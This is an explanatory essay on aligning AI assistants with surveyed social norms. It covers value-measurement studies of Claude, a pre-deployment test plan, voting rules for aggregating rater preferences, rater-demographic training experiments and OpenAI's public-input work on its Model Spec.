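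A version of Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, Claude expressed in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together, after accounting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. They found four main contrasts: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (a polished and confident result).

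The average differences between models were small. Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 towards deference. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Across languages, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that someone asking about a business plan in Hindi could get a different impression of how good it is than someone asking about the same plan in Russian.

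Studying a model's conversations can show things that a questionnaire can't, such as how the model treats the person it is talking to. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of Claude's conversations, found that Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of them, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

However, the method doesn't measure agreement with a population. There is no human benchmark for how warm a reply in Hindi should be, and Anthropic doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable or what causes it. The Decoder notes that the four contrasts cover only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, assigned the labels. Survey tests compare models with a clear human target but use artificial questions, so a developer needs both methods.

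### A test plan before deployment

Suppose a developer has fitted a model to Danish ratings of everyday behaviour and wants to release it as an assistant. The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and could then proceed as follows.

1. Compare the fitted model with the original and with a control trained on the same questions but with the original model's own answers. Differences between the fitted model and the control come from the Danish answers and not from the training format.
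2. Choose about 100 norms that were not in the training data and ask about each in three ways: what most Danes would think, whether the behaviour is appropriate, and what a user in that situation should do. The third question shouldn't mention a survey. Allow "it depends" every time, and count how often the model uses it. If 80% of the advice fits the survey, the margin of error with 100 norms is about 8 points.
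3. Ask two separate samples of Danes for advice on the same situations. Their agreement with each other shows how high a model could reasonably score. Have people check some of the matching, and ask for replies of similar length so that long lists don't distort the comparison.
4. Give the model tasks in which a norm matters but nobody mentions it, such as choosing a time for a phone call. Repeat them with the norm in the prompt.
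5. Rerun the tests for harmful answers, sycophancy and general ability. Small changes need large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2.4% to 4.7%, the developer needs about 1,000 prompts per model, if the two sets of answers are independent.
6. Before using a reward model, check that it prefers replies that fit Danish norms, including when the other reply is longer or more confident. Repeat steps 2 to 5 after any further training.
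7. Release the model to a small share of users and compare its conversations with those of the original model on similar tasks, separately for each language. People should check a sample of any labels that a model assigns.

If the model does well on the survey questions but gives poor advice, the developer should try stating the most important norms in the prompt before training it again. This takes little effort, and it was enough to bring GPT-4.1 close to a perfect score on SNIC. If the model gives good advice only when the norm is in the prompt, the developer should also test the original model with the same prompt, because the survey training may be unnecessary.

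## What agreement with a population justifies

Suppose the fitted Danish assistant passes all these tests. Its advice matches what most Danes would say, and it avoids scheduling calls at awkward moments without being reminded. The developer has then shown that the assistant agrees with Danes, but more testing won't show whether it *should* agree with them.

### The argument for surveyed norms

The case for fitting a model to surveyed norms is roughly as follows. Assistants talk to people and act among them, so other people's expectations apply to what they do. Norms help strangers get along without having to negotiate how to behave, on a bus for example. A representative sample is a fairer source of norms than a company's staff or the raters it hires. Finally, researchers can measure agreement with the sample, so outsiders can check a developer's claims.

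Much of this holds for everyday conventions. Leibo and colleagues aim their theory of appropriateness at these impersonal norms, which govern behaviour between strangers who may never meet again. They also regard the content of norms as largely arbitrary, so different societies can have opposite rules that work equally well. Where that is true, a majority can hardly be mistaken. If Danes generally avoid small talk on trains, avoiding it is the rule on Danish trains, and a model that recommends chatting is factually wrong about Denmark.

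The claim about fairness is weaker in practice because many respondents in the 90-society survey were students. Better sampling would fix that, but someone would still have to decide who writes the questions and how to combine the answers. The claim about measurement is true but weaker than it seems, because a model can "agree with the population" either by giving the most common answer or by reproducing the spread of answers, and a developer can report whichever score looks better.

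### When most people are wrong

Measuring agreement also treats ethical questions as having correct answers that a model can be scored against. Talat and colleagues (2021) object to this in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, their critique of Delphi, the early model that judged any act a user typed in. Quoting an earlier author, they describe ethical inquiry as something that people achieve together, within a society and its culture, rather than "a test to be passed". On this view, people work out what is right by arguing, and a score for matching their current answers doesn't measure that process.

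*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people think. Talat and colleagues also dispute this, calling it an inconsistent model of normative ethics, which tells people what is right. The distinction matters just as much for a model fitted to survey data. A survey can support the claim "Most people here would mind", but if the model says "That's wrong", a user will read it as a moral verdict whatever the training data were.

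A population can be wrong. Many norms that people once enforced against unmarried couples now look unfair, and some may have had little support even then. None of the landlords in the 1972 study would have turned an unmarried couple away, but they thought that many others would. An assistant fitted to those beliefs would have told a landlord that refusing was common, which might have helped preserve a rule that none of them wanted.

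One reply is that a survey gives evidence about what is right but doesn't determine it. Suppose 101 people judge a question separately, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. The majority's reliability therefore depends on people judging separately and being right more often than not. Norms fit the first condition badly, since people follow a norm partly because they expect others to. A thousand approving answers may therefore reflect far fewer independent judgements.

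A survey is much better evidence of how people will react than of whether their norms are right. If 80% of passengers say they mind loud calls, a loud caller will probably annoy somebody, and an adviser can use that fact without endorsing the norm.

Another reply is to set fixed limits that survey results cannot change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such a structure. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a small set of hard rules that no user or developer can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. Surveyed norms could be among the defaults, so that even a large majority could not make a model break a hard rule against helping with violence.

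This works for the worst cases, but it gives the hardest decisions back to the company's staff, whose judgement the survey was supposed to replace. A defender can answer that the limits are few and public, and that someone has to set them. OpenAI makes a version of this point when it says that intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which ethical trade-offs to make. But hard rules are too blunt for norms that are unfair without being dangerous, such as a custom of not inviting divorced people to weddings, and survey evidence is unreliable where a prejudice is widespread.

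### Whose population?

Suppose a visitor to Copenhagen, from a country where loud phone calls on buses are normal, asks an assistant whether to make one on a bus there. The assistant could follow the norms of Denmark, of the visitor's country, or of the visitor personally. The people who share a space have the strongest claim to set its norms, because they have to listen to the calls.

That counts against fitting an assistant to its user alone, even though this would please the most users. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that personalised models may also harm users by narrowing the information they receive and reinforcing what they already believe. On private matters, though, such as how to mourn or what to eat, the user's own norms should normally come first.

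National averages can also give too little weight to the people a norm affects most. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a country, and a certain joke about the minority is acceptable to 20% of its members and 80% of everyone else. The national figure is 74%. Leaving the minority out entirely would raise it only to 80%, so the minority's opinions have little effect. Reweighting the sample to match the population doesn't help, because the minority is already counted in proportion to its size. To give its opinions more weight, the developer has to decide that being the target of a joke counts for more than overhearing it, which survey data can't establish.

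Surveys leave out some people affected by an assistant, including young children, people who can't read the survey's language, and people in countries without a recent survey. Even among the populations surveyed, trained models can lose much more of the variety of opinion in some countries than in others.

### An experiment with different raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model changes depending on whose ratings it is trained on. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies to prompts about gender. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, so many were unpleasant. Participants rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale for each.

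Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the rating scale. People in the same group often disagreed too. Agreement on toxicity within groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

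The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on an equal number of ratings from each group. In further experiments they varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies. The table shows the difference in score between the two versions in each comparison, with the better-scoring version named first.

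| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Female and male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point and two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings and majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO and GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |

Changing the raters affected the models about as much as changing the rating scale, and much less than changing the training method. A company could recruit a perfectly balanced panel of raters and then make an undisclosed technical decision that more than cancels the benefit.

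"Better" here means rated better by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. This doesn't show that conservative participants would prefer the model trained on liberal ratings. The models with the worse scores were trained on ratings from the groups that found the original replies less toxic or more emotionally aware, as one would expect if lenient ratings lead to less change in the model.

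Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is a useful safety signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority vote. But averaging the ratings for each reply reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much, even though it also removes the disagreement by leaving one label per reply. Majority vote may have done worse because it loses information about how *strongly* people felt. Training only on replies with full agreement did worst, at 0.039, but raters agreed on only about 15% of the replies, so that model also had far less data. The two-point scale also lost data because it left out neutral ratings.

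The advantage of DPO over GRPO is also specific to this set-up, because results with GRPO depend heavily on the reward, as the experiments with rewards built from survey answers showed. The study covers two rich countries and one topic, and it underrepresents conservatives and older people.

### Why aggregation rules disagree

Majority vote and averaging produced different models because they are different voting rules. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, has long examined such rules. Halpern and colleagues survey recent work that applies the theory to training language models.

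In an invented example, a passenger asks an assistant, "Can I take a call on the bus?" The assistant has three possible replies, and the three groups that make up the population rank them differently.

| Group | Share | Best reply | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 40% | "Yes" | "Yes, but keep it short" | "No, send a message" |
| Considerate | 35% | "Yes, but keep it short" | "No, send a message" | "Yes" |
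| Strict | 25% | "No, send a message" | "Yes" | "Yes, but keep it short" |

The strict group wants a clear rule, preferably a "no", and dislikes qualified answers most of all.

If the most first choices win, the reply is "Yes", with 40%.

A standard reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, gives a different result. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every reply, it ranks replies by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the reply to another reply drawn at random. "Yes" wins 65% of comparisons with "Yes, but keep it short" and 40% with "No", averaging 52.5%. "Yes, but keep it short" averages 55% and "No" 42.5%, so the qualified answer gets the highest reward. The Borda rule typically favours broadly acceptable compromises over replies that some people love and others hate.

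Developers often replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training. In this example, 65% prefer "Yes" to "Yes, but keep it short", 75% prefer "Yes, but keep it short" to "No", and 60% prefer "No" to "Yes". These majority preferences form a cycle, even though every individual ranks the replies consistently. Each reply wins one comparison and loses one, so all three tie.

A fourth rule, the maximal lottery, leaves the circle in place and picks a reply at random. It sets the probabilities so that no other reply, or mixture of replies, would beat the lottery on average in a majority comparison. Here the probabilities are 50% for "Yes", 30% for "No" and 20% for "Yes, but keep it short", so the reply with the highest Borda score is the least likely to be picked.

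These results differ even though nobody's opinion changed. Even with a perfect survey of this population, the developer would still have to choose a rule for combining the answers, and standard training makes that choice implicitly. Training a model to match the distribution of answers avoids choosing one of them, but an assistant still has to tell the passenger something.

The Borda rule has another weakness, which matters for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer. If we add a fourth reply, "Yes, if you're quick", which people treat as identical to "Yes, but keep it short", then "Yes" beats both versions. Its average rises to 56.7% while the qualified answer's falls to 53.3%, so the reward model now scores "Yes" higher because of a paraphrase. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, though someone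 still has to define which replies count as similar.

A reward model may fail to learn a preference even when everyone shares it. A real reward model can't score each reply independently, because all its scores depend on the same internal numbers. In one simplified class of such models, there are cases where everyone prefers one reply and the trained model scores the other higher.

Choices between two replies also don't show how much people care. Suppose one reply is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's values together ranks the first reply higher, because nobody does badly. If each person makes only one comparison, the developer can't tell an indifferent population from a strongly divided one, since both split evenly. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are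 enough. Rating scales record some of this information, which is an advantage of survey data, provided that "extremely inappropriate" means about the same to everyone.

### Norms for people and norms for AI systems

Surveys of everyday norms ask what is appropriate for a *person* to do. Leibo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the answers apply to an AI system. In their theory, people follow norms by completing a pattern, as a language model does, rather than by calculating the benefits. They ask themselves how someone like them behaves in circumstances like these, so the answer depends on their role. The same act can be appropriate for a judge but not a litigant, or for an adult but not a child.

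An assistant has no established role of this kind. A friend may tell a white lie about a haircut, but people might reasonably want an assistant to be more truthful. The number of conversations also matters. It is ordinary for one person to write a persuasive political message to a neighbour, but a system that writes a different one for each of a million voters may distort an election, so someone could consistently approve of the first and object to the second.

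The theory's weakness that matters most here is its treatment of justification. The theory explains why people follow norms, but that explanation gives no one a reason to follow a bad one. Leibo and colleagues go further and describe rationality itself as conformity to a community's standards of reasoning. Critics of a norm then seem able to appeal only to other norms, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for a majority to be wrong.

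The main alternative is rational-choice theory, in which people follow norms because doing so serves their goals. Leibo and colleagues accept that such theories can explain many of the same facts, but prefer their own because it is simpler. A rational-choice theorist could reply that Leibo and colleagues' theory only seems simpler because it starts from a model trained on a whole culture's text, which already contains the preferences that a rational-choice theory has to specify.

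Norms also change, so a fitted model gradually goes out of date. Leibo and colleagues describe norms changing from below, as habits drift, and from above, as when a court decision shifts what people accept. If a widely used assistant keeps recommending the norms of the last survey, people may follow them for longer, and the next survey would then partly measure the assistant's influence. Retraining on new surveys would not prevent this, though nobody has shown it happening with survey-trained models.

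### Asking the public how a model should behave

Developers can avoid part of this problem by asking people about the model's behaviour instead of their own. An early example is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2024. In ordinary constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles and trains the model to follow them. The collective version used public input to decide on the principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list still combines people's preferences, and that someone must use discretion when its principles conflict.

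For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking. OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which participants did not have to read, and compared the two sets of rankings.

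The participants and the ranking model agreed about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. If it counts pairs of replies, guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

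OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher's drafts captured subtler points, including what participants valued in a conversation with indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

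The review could consider things that participants had no chance to weigh. Because they judged one conversation at a time, a permissive reply might look harmless even if the rule behind it would allow manipulation on a large scale. That is a good reason for a review, but the review also means that OpenAI made the final decisions, with the public only advising. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it lists legitimacy among the project's limitations.

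The case of erotica shows how little a result of this kind can settle. OpenAI deferred a change on the subject in August 2025, then said in October that it would allow erotic content for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports the criticism that followed and the chief executive's defence of the decision. Consulting a sample of 1,000 people had not led to a decision that the wider public would simply accept.

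By March 2026, OpenAI was describing collective alignment as one of several channels for public feedback. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from different departments approves each update.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that the update adds a default on following social norms. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, also mentioned respect for social norms, but under the heading "Reflect well on OpenAI", so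 the reason has shifted from the company's reputation to the people affected.

A default of this kind makes modest and sensible use of survey data. The rule comes from a public document that people can criticise, and the survey helps a model identify which norms are relevant in Denmark or Japan.

### Simulating a view and giving advice

How much agreement to aim for also depends on the use. An assistant advising a husband should say that beating his wife is never justifiable, but a simulated respondent has to reproduce views that the researcher rejects. On the question about wife-beating, the most accurate model in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* answered "never justifiable" for everyone, although people's answers in Kenya varied widely. A charity that relied on the model's answers could conclude that Kenya needed no campaign against domestic violence.

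An adviser should know what people think but need not agree with them. The October Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026), takes a similar position on the user's own wishes. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. For norms, this means telling the passenger that most people on the bus would mind the call, then leaving the choice to the passenger. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A norm that the user considers unjust would be such a case.

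Sometimes the adviser shouldn't mention the norm at all. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Many people disapprove of tobacco companies, but under the Spec the model should write the plan without asking the user to justify it. High disapproval in a survey doesn't justify lecturing someone who has broken no rule and hasn't asked for moral advice.

Assistants that act for their users, such as by sending messages or booking appointments, need a stricter standard. The people they contact never chose to deal with an assistant and can't ignore it the way a user can ignore its advice. Out of ordinary courtesy, the assistant should follow those people's norms by default, and the user should need a reason to override that default.

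A developer who wants both a simulator and an assistant should therefore keep them separate, preferably as two models. Training that makes a simulator more faithful to hostile or prejudiced respondents could make an assistant worse, and safety training that improves the assistant can remove answers the simulator is supposed to reproduce.
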